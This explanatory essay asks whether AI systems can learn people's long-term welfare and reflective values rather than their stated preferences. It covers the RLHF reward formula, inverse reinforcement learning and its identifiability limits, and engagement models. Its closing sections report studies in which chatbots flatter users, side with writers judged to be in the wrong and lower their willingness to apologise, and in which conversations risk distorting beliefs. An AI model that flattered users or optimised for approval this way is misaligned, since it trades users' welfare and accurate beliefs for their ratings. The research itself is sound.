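# Can AI Systems Learn and Check Long-Term Value Beyond Stated Preferences?

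## Three meanings of long-term value, and how AI systems learn preferences

Developers train AI assistants partly on stated preferences, which are what people say they prefer, including their ratings of the assistant's answers and their choices between two answers. These preferences can miss long-term value, a term that covers three things: a person's later welfare (how well their life goes for them), the values people would hold on reflection, and the welfare of future generations. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, do not yet know whether a system could learn any of these, or whether anyone could confirm that it had.

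A student has an essay due tomorrow. One assistant writes the essay, while another asks what the student wants to argue and comments on a rough draft. The student says they prefer the first assistant and gives it a high rating. A year later, the student wishes they had learned to write. The rating was sincere and accurately reflected what the student wanted that evening.

The regret could be about later welfare, if the student now gets lower marks and takes a whole weekend to write a job application. It could also be that the student now understands what the essay was practice for and judges that writing it would have been worth a bad evening. That would be evidence about values on reflection, the values people would hold with better information and more careful thought. A person can endorse a choice on reflection even though it reduced their later welfare. A student who handed over the essay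 to sit with a sick grandfather may write badly for years, and suffer for it, but still conclude after long thought that they chose rightly.

The student's choice affects future generations only if many students do the same thing. If most of them let AI write their essays, children born decades later might find few teachers who write well enough to teach writing. Those children gave no ratings for an AI system to learn from. The student might also live well, think carefully, and still not care about them, so evidence about one person's welfare or considered values does not establish what future generations need.

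Learning a target is separate from checking that a system has learned it. An assistant whose coaching improved students' writing would serve their later welfare in that respect even if nobody measured the improvement. Another assistant might pass every test by coaching only on the kind of prompt its developer uses for testing. Writing the target down neither teaches it to a system nor shows that the system has learned it. Anthropic publishes a constitution that describes the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models, and uses it in training. In the post introducing the current version, the company warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution.

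### What would count as evidence of welfare

Checking for later welfare requires some view of what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the main theories into hedonism, desire theories and objective-list theories, and adherents of each would interpret the student's regret differently.

Hedonists hold that a person's life goes well to the extent that pleasure outweighs pain. Their evidence is how the person feels over the whole period, which psychologists try to measure with self-reports and daily questionnaires. A hedonist would weigh the relief of that evening against the frustrations of the following year. Critics reply with Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give someone a convincing, lifelong illusion, such as having written a great novel. Nozick thought it would be a mistake to plug in, because people want to do things,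 not just have the experience of doing them.

On a desire-satisfaction theory, a life goes well when the person gets what they want. Choices then become the main evidence, and economists adopted the view partly because pleasures are hard to measure. It is hard to decide which desires count, since the student wanted a finished essay and later wanted a skill. Adding up satisfied desires does not help much. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, which the user can always satisfy for free. Taking it would add many satisfied desires, but few people would say it made the user's life better. Some philosophers therefore count the desires a person would have if fully informed, which brings welfare close to values on reflection.

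Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person apart from any pleasure they bring or desire they satisfy. On this view, a writing test would be more direct evidence of the student's welfare than a satisfaction survey, and a student who never regretted anything could still have lost something. Critics call this view élitist. The list rests on reflective judgement, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that hedonism and desire theories do too. A developer who measures welfare by a questionnaire, a record of choices or a skills test therefore takes a side, at least partly, among these theories.

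### Reward, policy and discount factor

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains its basic terms with the example of a thermostat that learns to keep a room at 70°F. At each step, the thermostat measures the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It receives a reward of 1 if the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The rule it uses to choose an action based on the temperature is called its policy. The policy starts out close to random, and training adjusts it to increase the total reward.

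The total usually includes a discount factor, written γ, which is the weight given to a benefit that arrives one step later, relative to the same benefit now. With rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, training raises the sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one. With γ at 0.99 it counts for about 90%, and with γ at 1 it counts in full.

### From comparisons to a trained assistant

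A programmer can write the reward for a warm room in one line, but nobody knows how to do that for a good answer to a question. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead fits the reward to human judgements. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) made this work with large neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors picked the better of two clips of behaviour, each one or two seconds long, taking three to five seconds on average. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip.

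Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They began by having contractors write sample answers, which the model learned to imitate. Then came the steps that give RLHF its name:

1. Contractors compared answers. They ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. The training set covered about 33,000 prompts.
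2. The researchers trained a reward model on those pairs. A reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, which should be higher for the answer that people preferred.
3. The language model then became the policy. It generated answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and the training algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty on drifting too far from the starting model guarded against overoptimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the intended value falls.

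Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the unmodified GPT-3 about 85% of the time, so the method does well at its aim. Training has since become more complicated. The September 2026 version of Lambert's textbook treats RLHF as one of several components, alongside imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics. The last of these is newer and does nothing by itself for the student, because a correct solution earns the same reward whether or not the student learns anything.

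### The formula and what it leaves out

The reward model usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Write r(A) for the score of answer A and r(B) for the score of answer B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the finished essay (A) scores one point higher than the coaching (B). Since exp(−1) is about 0.37, the model predicts that 1/1.37, or about 73%, of raters prefer the finished essay. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

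Training works in the opposite direction, inferring scores from choices. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. With a gap of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked the essay and 1.31 if the rater picked the coaching. If 73 of every 100 raters pick the essay, a gap of about 1 minimizes the total penalty.

The prediction depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding ten points to both doesn't change it. A score of 4 therefore doesn't measure how much good an answer did. Ouyang and colleagues had to set the zero point by convention, and shifted the scores so that the contractors' own sample answers averaged zero. A reward model is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the intended value. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, contrasts it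 with an absolute measuring device.

In the formula, each score depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on anything that happens afterwards. For example, students who receive finished essays might still learn to write, or they might never learn. If raters make the same choices in both cases, the comparisons are identical and the same reward model fits them. Training then pushes the assistant towards finished essays equally hard in either case.

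The discount factor does not solve this problem. Lambert explains that developers who use RLHF usually set it to 1, which gives later steps the same weight as earlier ones. However, these steps are the small pieces of text that make up a single answer, and the episode normally ends when the answer does, so it includes nothing from the student's next year. Developers can treat a longer conversation as one episode, but that extends the horizon only to the end of the conversation. Christiano and colleagues also left discounting out of their formula. They noted that this could mean treating the human as indifferent to when things happen, but this applied only within clips that lasted two seconds at most.

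Raters can think ahead. Someone who compares the essay with the coaching may choose the coaching because it will serve the student better, and the reward model will then learn to score coaching higher. But the data record only the rater's forecast on the day, and no later observation corrects it if it was wrong. Ouyang and colleagues found such forecasts hard to get. Early in the project they asked contractors to mark answers as potentially harmful, then dropped the question because it took too much speculation about how people would use the text. The contractors had not written most of the prompts and could not see where the answers would end up.

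The formula also leaves out people whose preferences nobody asked about. About 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, supplied InstructGPT's training judgements, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, and its customers supplied most of the prompts. Ouyang and colleagues claim only that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group. They add that a customer may want people to spend as much time as possible on its platform, which those people may not want.

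They did test how far the preferences carried over, by splitting the contractors into five groups, training reward models on four groups at a time and testing them on the group left out. The reward models predicted the choices of contractors they had learned from with 72% accuracy, and those of the others with 70%. That is encouraging for other people hired in the same way, but nobody can run the same test on future generations. Accuracy is also the wrong measure for the student's purposes, because a reward model could predict every rater's choice and still carry no information about who learns to write.

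### What alignment papers mean by "values"

Other alignment work also uses preferences the way InstructGPT did. For *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 alignment papers to find out what their authors took human values to be. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described human values. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% started from principles. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call the preference-based approach preferentist and reject it. About 91% of the annotated papers named no particular group whose values a system should follow, and 53% treated values as fixed over time.

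These percentages partly reflect how the reviewers chose papers. They started from four heavily cited papers, gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept those in which values were a central concern. Three of the four starting papers, including the 2017 and 2022 papers described above, are about training from human feedback. Work that cites them is bound to lean towards preferences, which helps explain the 82%.

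The annotators also found their own questions hard to answer. Pairs of readers agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines value, with a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On the question about preferences and principles, they agreed 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.47. The 79% should be treated as a rough figure, and the review describes the research that grew up around RLHF more reliably than alignment research in general. If a paper in that line of research reports that a model became better aligned with human values but doesn't define those values, a reader cannot tell whether the result concerns what the student wanted that evening or what the student needed a year later.

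## What a person's choices can reveal about their values

People also show what they want by what they do. Economists call the preferences they infer from a person's choices revealed preferences. If the student asks for a finished essay every time one is due, the student's revealed preference is for finished essays, even if they say they want to learn.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for working out rewards from behaviour. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with a policy and searching for the rewards behind it. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, describe the ingredients, which amount to this procedure:

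1. Observe how a person behaves in some environment.
2. Assume a behavioural model, which is a rule that gives the policy a person would follow if they had certain rewards.
3. Invert the rule by searching for rewards that would produce the observed behaviour.

Engineers have used IRL to predict how vehicles move and to guide self-driving cars, according to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If the goal is only to drive like a person, it matters little whether the inferred rewards match what the human driver cared about. An assistant meant to serve the student's later welfare has to learn more than the student's habits, because rewards that only reproduce those habits would have it write essays for the student indefinitely. IRL also needs people to observe, so it can learn about future generations only through what living people do for them.

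### Boltzmann rationality

A behavioural model could say that people always choose the best available action, but then a single slip would be impossible to explain. A common alternative is Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better actions more often and make their mistakes at random. The probability that a person in situation s takes action a is

P(a | s) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, b))

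where the sum runs over every action b that the person could take. Q\*(s, a) is the total discounted reward the person can expect if they take action a now and act as well as possible afterwards. The number β sets how reliable they are. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they almost always choose the best action.

With two actions and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with long-run values in place of scores, so people again have a 73% chance of picking an action worth 1 more than the alternative. At β = 3, the chance is 95%.

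Now suppose the student asks for the finished essay nine times out of ten. At β = 1, the formula implies that the essay is worth about 2.2 more than the coaching in the long run. But the student may be giving in to the deadline each time, which would be a systematic error. Boltzmann rationality allows only for random errors, so IRL would treat this one as a preference for the essay.

Even if the behavioural model is correct, behaviour does not completely determine the rewards. Doubling every reward and halving β leaves every choice the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes a subtler change that also preserves choices, and traces it to a 2002 result by the economists Magnac and Thesmar. An observer can add a bonus for reaching a situation and subtract it, adjusted for discounting, from the reward for everything the person might do next. The bonus cancels out,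 so the person behaves as before. Values are identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would settle which values produced it. Here, the data would settle them only up to such bonuses.

The observer must also know what options the person thought they had. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that if the observer leaves out a person's beliefs and constraints, the inferred rewards can wrongly include their effects. For example, a student who didn't know the assistant could coach would look the same to the observer as one who didn't want coaching.

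### Separating values from irrationality

All of this assumes that the observer already knows the behavioural model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what happens when the observer has to infer that model as well as the person's preferences. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function are compatible with a policy π if p(R) = π.

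The proof assumes that the observer already knows how the environment works and what the person would do in every situation (the person's policy, π), so watching for longer would add nothing. Even then, every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, because for any reward function R, there is a planner that ignores R and always outputs π.

Three of the compatible pairs are especially simple. Let R give 1 point for whatever the person actually does in each situation and 0 points for anything else. Then the student's requests for finished essays fit all of these accounts:

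- **Rational pursuit of R.** The student wants finished essays and always picks the action with the highest reward.
- **Anti-rational pursuit of −R.** The student hates handing over an essay, and always picks the action with the lowest reward.
- **No preferences at all.** Every action has a reward of zero, and the student asks for essays as a reflex.

These accounts predict exactly the same behavior from the student, but they imply different ways to help. An assistant should write the essay if the first account is right and refuse if the second is right. If the third is right, it makes no difference. The potential loss from a mistake is large. Regret is the gap between the reward someone could have had and the reward they got. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever policy an assistant follows, its regret is at least half of the worst possible under some reward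 function compatible with the behavior.

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Suppose a program produces the simplest pair of planner and rewards that fits the student's behaviour. A short instruction can run that planner on those rewards to produce the policy, and a few more can turn the policy into any of the three accounts above, so none of them can be much more complex than the simplest pair. Similarly, putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the rewards in the true account of the student, whatever it is, gives the same behaviour and the opposite values while adding almost nothing to the program's length.

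They also argue that the true account is more complex than the three simple ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. A realistic planner has to include the strength of each bias. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, which they support with examples but don't prove. Even if it is false, we still can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's values from the opposite values.

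The proofs depend on the programming language. The true account is the simplest in a language that represents it with a single symbol, but someone would already have to know the student's values to design that language. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem either.

Hardly anyone thinks that students always do what they hate most, so a developer can forbid the anti-rational planner. Armstrong and Mindermann would not object, because their point is that something other than the data has to forbid it. That still leaves the differences among planners that do resemble people.

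### The gym membership

People seem to treat delay differently from how the standard models assume. Most IRL methods assume exponential discounting, in which people apply a fixed discount factor γ at every step. Skalse and Abate cite a large behavioural literature suggesting that hyperbolic discounting fits people better. In hyperbolic discounting, a reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and then flattens out.

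Their main example uses k = 1. A person can buy a gym membership, which has a reward of −1, or go home, which has a reward of 0. After buying, they can exercise, at −16, or go home. If they exercise, they get to enjoy the benefits, at 30. The weights for now, one step later and two steps later are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, so at the start the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

This is better than going home. But once the person has bought the membership, exercise is immediate and the benefits are one step away, so exercising is worth

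−16 + 30/2 = −1

Now going home is better. The person's rewards haven't changed, and they have learned nothing new.

This can't happen with exponential discounting. The plan would then be worth −1 + γ(−16 + 30γ) at the start, where the part in brackets is the value of exercising once the membership has been bought. If that value is negative, so is the value of the whole plan, and nobody would buy the membership intending to use it. The economist R. H. Strotz showed in 1955 that exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads to such reversals.

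The person's choice depends on how they handle the conflict. A resolute person sticks to the plan that looked best at the start, so they buy the membership and exercise. A naive person also buys it, expecting to exercise, but then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that they would pay 1 for the membership and then not exercise, so they go straight home without buying it.

These people have identical rewards and discount functions, but an observer who assumed exponential discounting could conclude that the sophisticated person doesn't care about the benefits of exercise and that the naive person enjoys paying for gym memberships.

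### Recovering a more patient plan

Even if the observer avoids this mistake and knows exactly how the person discounts, an assistant concerned with the person's later welfare might not want to copy their impatience. It might want to infer their rewards and work out what a more patient person with those rewards would do. Skalse and Abate prove that the inferred rewards can be too ambiguous for this. Patience here means waiting within one life; discounting across generations raises other questions.

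The construction in their proof is easy to apply to the gym. Add 20 to the reward for buying a membership, and subtract 40 from both of the actions available right after it:

| Action | Original rewards | Rival rewards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Go home without buying | 0 | 0 |
| Buy the membership | −1 | 19 |
| Exercise | −16 | −56 |
| Go home after buying | 0 | −40 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 |

For someone with the hyperbolic discount function above, 40 points one step later exactly offset 20 points now, so the full plan is still worth 1 at the start. After the purchase, both options are worse by the same amount, so going home is still better by 1. The original and rival rewards therefore lead to the same behaviour, whether the person is resolute, naive or sophisticated.

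The original and rival rewards lead to different best policies for a patient person. With exponential discounting and γ = 0.9, the full plan is worth 8.9 under the original rewards, so the best policy is to buy the membership and exercise. Under the rival rewards, the plan is worth −7.1, and the best policy is to stay away from the gym. An assistant would not know which policy to encourage, even if it had watched this person forever.

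Theorems 8 and 9 in the paper generalise the problem. Theorem 8 says that for any two discount functions that differ somewhere within the longest possible sequence of steps, there is an environment in which every reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour under the person's discounting but different behaviour under the other discounting. Theorem 9 has a stronger condition, that the two discount functions give different weights to a reward one step away, relative to a reward now. Under that condition, the result holds in any environment where the person's actions affect the chance of reaching at least one state before the end, so such environments are not rare. In both theorems, the counterpart can also have a different best policy under exponential discounting, unless the person's own discounting already matches exponential discounting in the relevant way.

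The theorems assume a finite number of situations and actions, a fixed limit on episode length, and a person whose choices follow a resolute, naive or sophisticated version of Boltzmann rationality. They also assume that the observer knows the environment and has unlimited data, but has no prior views about which rewards are plausible. This last assumption matters a lot because the person's behaviour fits both sets of rewards equally well. The rival rewards describe someone who loves paying for a membership and suffers badly whenever they go home with one. Most observers would find that far-fetched, but only because of what they already know about people.

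### An impulsive and a reflective self

Online platforms face a similar problem when they interpret the time users spend on them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, comparing a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips or may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

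In their model, a user looks at one item after another. The user has an impulsive self, which reacts to the current item, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. After each item, the impulsive self wants another with probability p. If it does, the user continues automatically. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self gets an average value of v from each item while it is interested. It remains interested after each item with probability q, and once it loses interest, it gets nothing more from the session. With each item, it also gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

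A session thus has a part that the reflective self wants, which lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and a part in which the impulsive self keeps going, which lasts p/(1 − p) items. The average session length is

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

and the net value to the reflective self is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the platform at all.

Suppose v is 3, W is 1, and a platform tries two changes to its content. The first raises q, which holds the reflective self's interest for longer. The second raises p, which makes it harder to stop.

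| Content | p | q | Session length | Value to the reflective self |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3 items | 3 |
| More interesting | 0.50 | 0.75 | 5 items | 7 |
| Harder to stop | 0.75 | 0.50 | 5 items | 1 |

Both changes lengthen the average session from three items to five. One more than doubles the value of a visit and the other cuts it by two-thirds, but a platform that measures only session length would rate them equally. If the platform kept raising p, sessions would grow to six items at p = 0.8, where a visit is worth nothing. Any further increase would make the user quit, and engagement, which had risen steadily until then, would drop to zero.

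The platform in this model has no advertising revenue and only wants to make its users happy. It fails because it assumes that users' choices reveal what they actually prefer. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that session length is a good guide when no content is very hard to stop consuming and all items have roughly the same value. Maximising engagement then comes close to maximising the user's welfare. Without those conditions, maximising engagement can fail even when the impulsive self has no influence, for example if a long series of instructional videos keeps people watching when one short video would have been enough.

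In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how much effort it would take for users to correct a system that misreads them. His model keeps the two selves, but the reflective self now decides whether to accept a suggestion and the impulsive self determines how long the user stays with it. The algorithm is designed to maximise engagement and infers what kind of user it has from the suggestions they accept.

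One of his examples is someone who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a distracting singer. Say that calm music is worth 10 to them during work and the singer is worth 8, although they listen to the singer for twice as long. To get calm music, they have to turn down the singer and lose 8 each time. If other users' tastes push the algorithm strongly towards the singer, this is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. Shirali measures how far by the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which has to exceed

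10 / (10 − 8) = 5 interactions

If the singer were worth 9, a user's horizon would have to exceed 10 for them to ever decline the singer. Users with shorter horizons always accept the singer, so they behave just like users who really prefer the singer.

It helps to give users a signal that takes a little effort to send, such as a button for showing disinterest. If clicking it reduces the user's payoff by 0.5, the required horizon in this example falls from 5 interactions to 3.25, because the user no longer has to turn the singer down every time to influence later suggestions. These theorems assume idealised users who know what each option is worth to them, and an algorithm that knows how each type of user behaves. They also complicate IRL, because a user who turns down the singer to influence later suggestions is refusing something they value at 8. An observer who took the refusal at face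 value would conclude that the user dislikes the singer.

### What could rule out the wrong values

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to add normative assumptions, claims about which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational that can't be learned from observation alone. Kleinberg and colleagues make one when they treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual preferences. Such assumptions can change what the assistant should do. If a developer assumes that deadlines make students act against their interests, the nine requests for finished essays are evidence of pressure, and the assistant should offer coaching. If the developer assumes that the student knows best how to spend an evening, the same requests are evidence that the assistant should write the essay. The developer can't learn from more requests which assumption is right, and Armstrong and Mindermann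 warn that a wrong model of someone's rewards can lead to disastrous decisions made with high confidence.

Looking at how a person decides, as well as what they choose, might help reveal their values. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who is playing poker against Bob and calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Both procedures lead her to call, but anyone who could inspect them would see the difference. The inspector would still have to assume that a quantity labelled "probability of winning" in Alice's procedure really represents that probability, and the quantities in a human brain aren't labelled at all.

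Observing people in several environments can remove some of the ambiguity. Suppose the gym makes new members wait one step before their first visit. For a naive person, the plan is then worth about 1.2 at the start under the original rewards and 7.8 under the rival ones. At β = 1, they would buy the membership 76% of the time under the original rewards and more than 99% of the time under the rival ones, so an observer could tell the two sets of rewards apart. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a more general proof from 2022 that inferred rewards will transfer to new environments if the observed environments differ enough in how actions lead to consequences, even though the data don't fully identify the rewards. However, the gym calculation works only because the observer already knows the person's planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's policy already covers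 what the person would do in every situation, and an anti-rational planner with reversed rewards still matches it.

Choices people make to restrict themselves are more informative than most. The sophisticated person at the gym would pay up to 1 for a contract that forced them to exercise, which is hard to explain if they don't care about the benefits. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms track how many users voluntarily add breaks to their feeds. If the number rises as the platform optimises for engagement, the extra engagement is probably bad for users. But people ask for restrictions only if they foresee the temptation. A naive person expects to exercise anyway and won't pay for the contract, so people who don't ask for restrictions may still be conflicted. The observer also has to give the person's preference when signing the contract more weight than their later wish to break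 it.

The decision to visit a platform can serve the same purpose, because in the model the reflective self makes it. Suppose users differ in W, the value of their other activities. With the starting content above, people visit if W is below 2. The more interesting content raises that limit to 2.4, while the harder-to-stop content lowers it to 1.2, so people with more valuable alternatives stay away. The number of visitors can therefore distinguish the two kinds of content, which session length could not. This method fails if people arrive without deciding to, for instance through a video embedded on another site.

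Platforms can also survey people about how much they wanted to see. In the model, users see five items on average with either kind of content, but they want to see four of the more interesting kind and two of the harder-to-stop kind. The gap between the number they see and the number they want equals p/(1 − p), so platforms can use the answers to estimate p. Because surveys yield far less data than clicks, Kleinberg and colleagues propose using them to find out when engagement is a reliable guide, rather than to replace it. They also warn against just minimising the gap, which would be zero for someone who never visited.

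This approach assumes that people can report what they would want on reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which the order of the questions changed people's answers about their values, and in which people failed to notice their own biases. Researchers can measure whether people's approval tracks their later welfare, but a survey taken right after a session may miss harms that appear only months later.

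Language models might supply the missing knowledge of the mistakes people make. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and that these judgements often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Human writing, from novels to advice columns, is full of such judgements, and language models learn from a great deal of it. A model could therefore classify the anti-rational student as absurd and the student under deadline pressure as familiar, without anyone writing a theory of human bias.

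The theorem still applies here, because writing is also behaviour. Treating "I wish I had learned to write" as evidence of what someone values, rather than as one more thing they do, is a normative assumption, though a very reasonable one. General knowledge of a bias also doesn't show how strongly it affects this student. And the judgements in human writing conflict. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and experiments in which people disagreed about which choice was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. If half the writers a model learned from would call the student lazy and the other half would call the evening well spent, the model could report the split accurately, but that wouldn't settle whether it should write the essay.

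## Whether users' approval matches their later welfare

Collecting more of the student's requests won't settle what the student values, but researchers can ask people later how they are doing. Several teams have now done this with chatbots. The experiments described here lasted at most a month and mainly measured welfare with questionnaires about mood, loneliness or relationships. These measures fit a hedonist view of welfare better than one that counts whether the student learned to write.

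### Approval in real conversations

The largest body of evidence comes from ordinary use of Anthropic's Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations from mid-December 2025. They define disempowerment as coming to hold false beliefs, making value judgements that aren't really one's own, or acting against one's values. A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so they mostly rated disempowerment *potential*, the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects.

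A small Claude model first filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. For actions, a user who asks "should I send this now?" counts as mild, while one who hands over many decisions in different areas of life counts as severe. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a moderate rating from the model would still count as matching a mild rating from a human.

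Severe potential was rare. Its most common kind, the potential to distort beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but fewer than 1% of those about software.

The finding about approval comes from a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs-up more often than average. This held for all three kinds of potential and was similar across topics.

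This correlation could arise in several ways without Claude's behaviour causing the approval. Someone who already trusts Claude may both delegate more to it and rate it more highly. The people who leave ratings may be unusual, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a different answer. Potential also doesn't mean that harm occurred. Sharma and colleagues compare it to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicine and shapes what the patient believes about their illness, but may still serve the patient well.

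In a few conversations, users revealed what had happened next, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and regretting it. Conversations with signs of such regretted actions got fewer thumbs-up than average, while those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs got more. This makes sense because users can mark Claude down only for harm they have noticed, and someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy thinks Claude helped them see it.

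A reward model doesn't necessarily inherit this pattern. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. For each prompt, they sampled up to 32 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. This made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common, so in this test the reward model didn't amplify users' apparent preference for such answers or correct for it.

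### Wanting a chatbot more while liking it less

An experiment can separate the effects of a chatbot's behaviour from the effects of who chooses to use it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how much a chatbot acted as if it wanted to befriend its user. They trained a steering vector, a pattern of numbers added to the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, as it writes. Adding the vector makes the model joke, claim to have feelings and show interest in the user, while subtracting it makes the model formal and distant. They scaled the vector by a multiplier, λ, from −1 (coldest) to +1 (warmest). They estimate that the median model released in 2025 behaves like Llama at a λ of about 0.28.

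They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions and asked them to talk to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned the topic, either personal and emotional matters or UK policy.

In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had come to like the warm versions less and the cold ones more. A developer who collected ratings only from first conversations would have overestimated how much people would keep enjoying warmth. Appeal peaked at moderate values of λ and was lower at the warmest setting.

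Attachment changed differently. Participants reported each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended, and this sadness grew by about 2 points a week on average. It grew faster with the warmer versions, although most of the rise came in the last week, when people were about to lose access. Meanwhile, they felt less understood by the chatbot as the weeks passed. Kirk and colleagues compare this to research on addiction, in which people can go on wanting something they like less and less. They classified 23% of participants as following that pattern. It was somewhat more common among people who got a warm version, with about one extra case for every 23 people who got a warm version rather than a cold one. However, 45% of participants came to both like and want the chatbot more.

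Using a warm rather than a cold version made no detectable difference to well-being. Participants filled in standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. For emotional health, the difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05. For social health it was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. These narrow intervals make a large average benefit or harm over one month unlikely. They are weak evidence about vulnerable people or the effects of a year's use. Because everyone followed a schedule, the experiment also can't show how much time people would choose to spend with each version.

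The subject of the conversations had a small effect. People who discussed personal matters finished the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations lower than people who discussed policy. In a separate study, 1,506 people had only one conversation and came back a month later. The people who discussed personal matters were no worse off than this group, while those who discussed policy were better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that discussing personal matters failed to improve emotional health rather than directly harming it, although they had not randomly assigned people between the two studies.

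### Chatbots that agree too much

Sycophancy, in which a chatbot agrees with or flatters its users excessively, seems more likely to harm them than warmth, which people can enjoy without losing anything. Cheng, Lee and colleagues began by measuring how common sycophancy is in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026). They gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

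They then asked 800 people to discuss a past conflict of their own in eight rounds of conversation with a chatbot. Half got a sycophantic version. On seven-point scales, these participants felt about 1 point more in the right than the other half, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. But they rated the chatbot's answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again.

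Cheng and colleagues asked about intentions straight after the conversation and did not check whether anyone later apologised or whether the friendship recovered. Some relationships are not worth repairing, and a missing apology may hurt the other person more than the user. A companion experiment with 804 people partly avoids this problem by using written conflicts in which forum readers agreed on who was wrong. Its effects were larger, at about 2 points and 1.3 points, but the participants were imagining themselves in someone else's quarrel.

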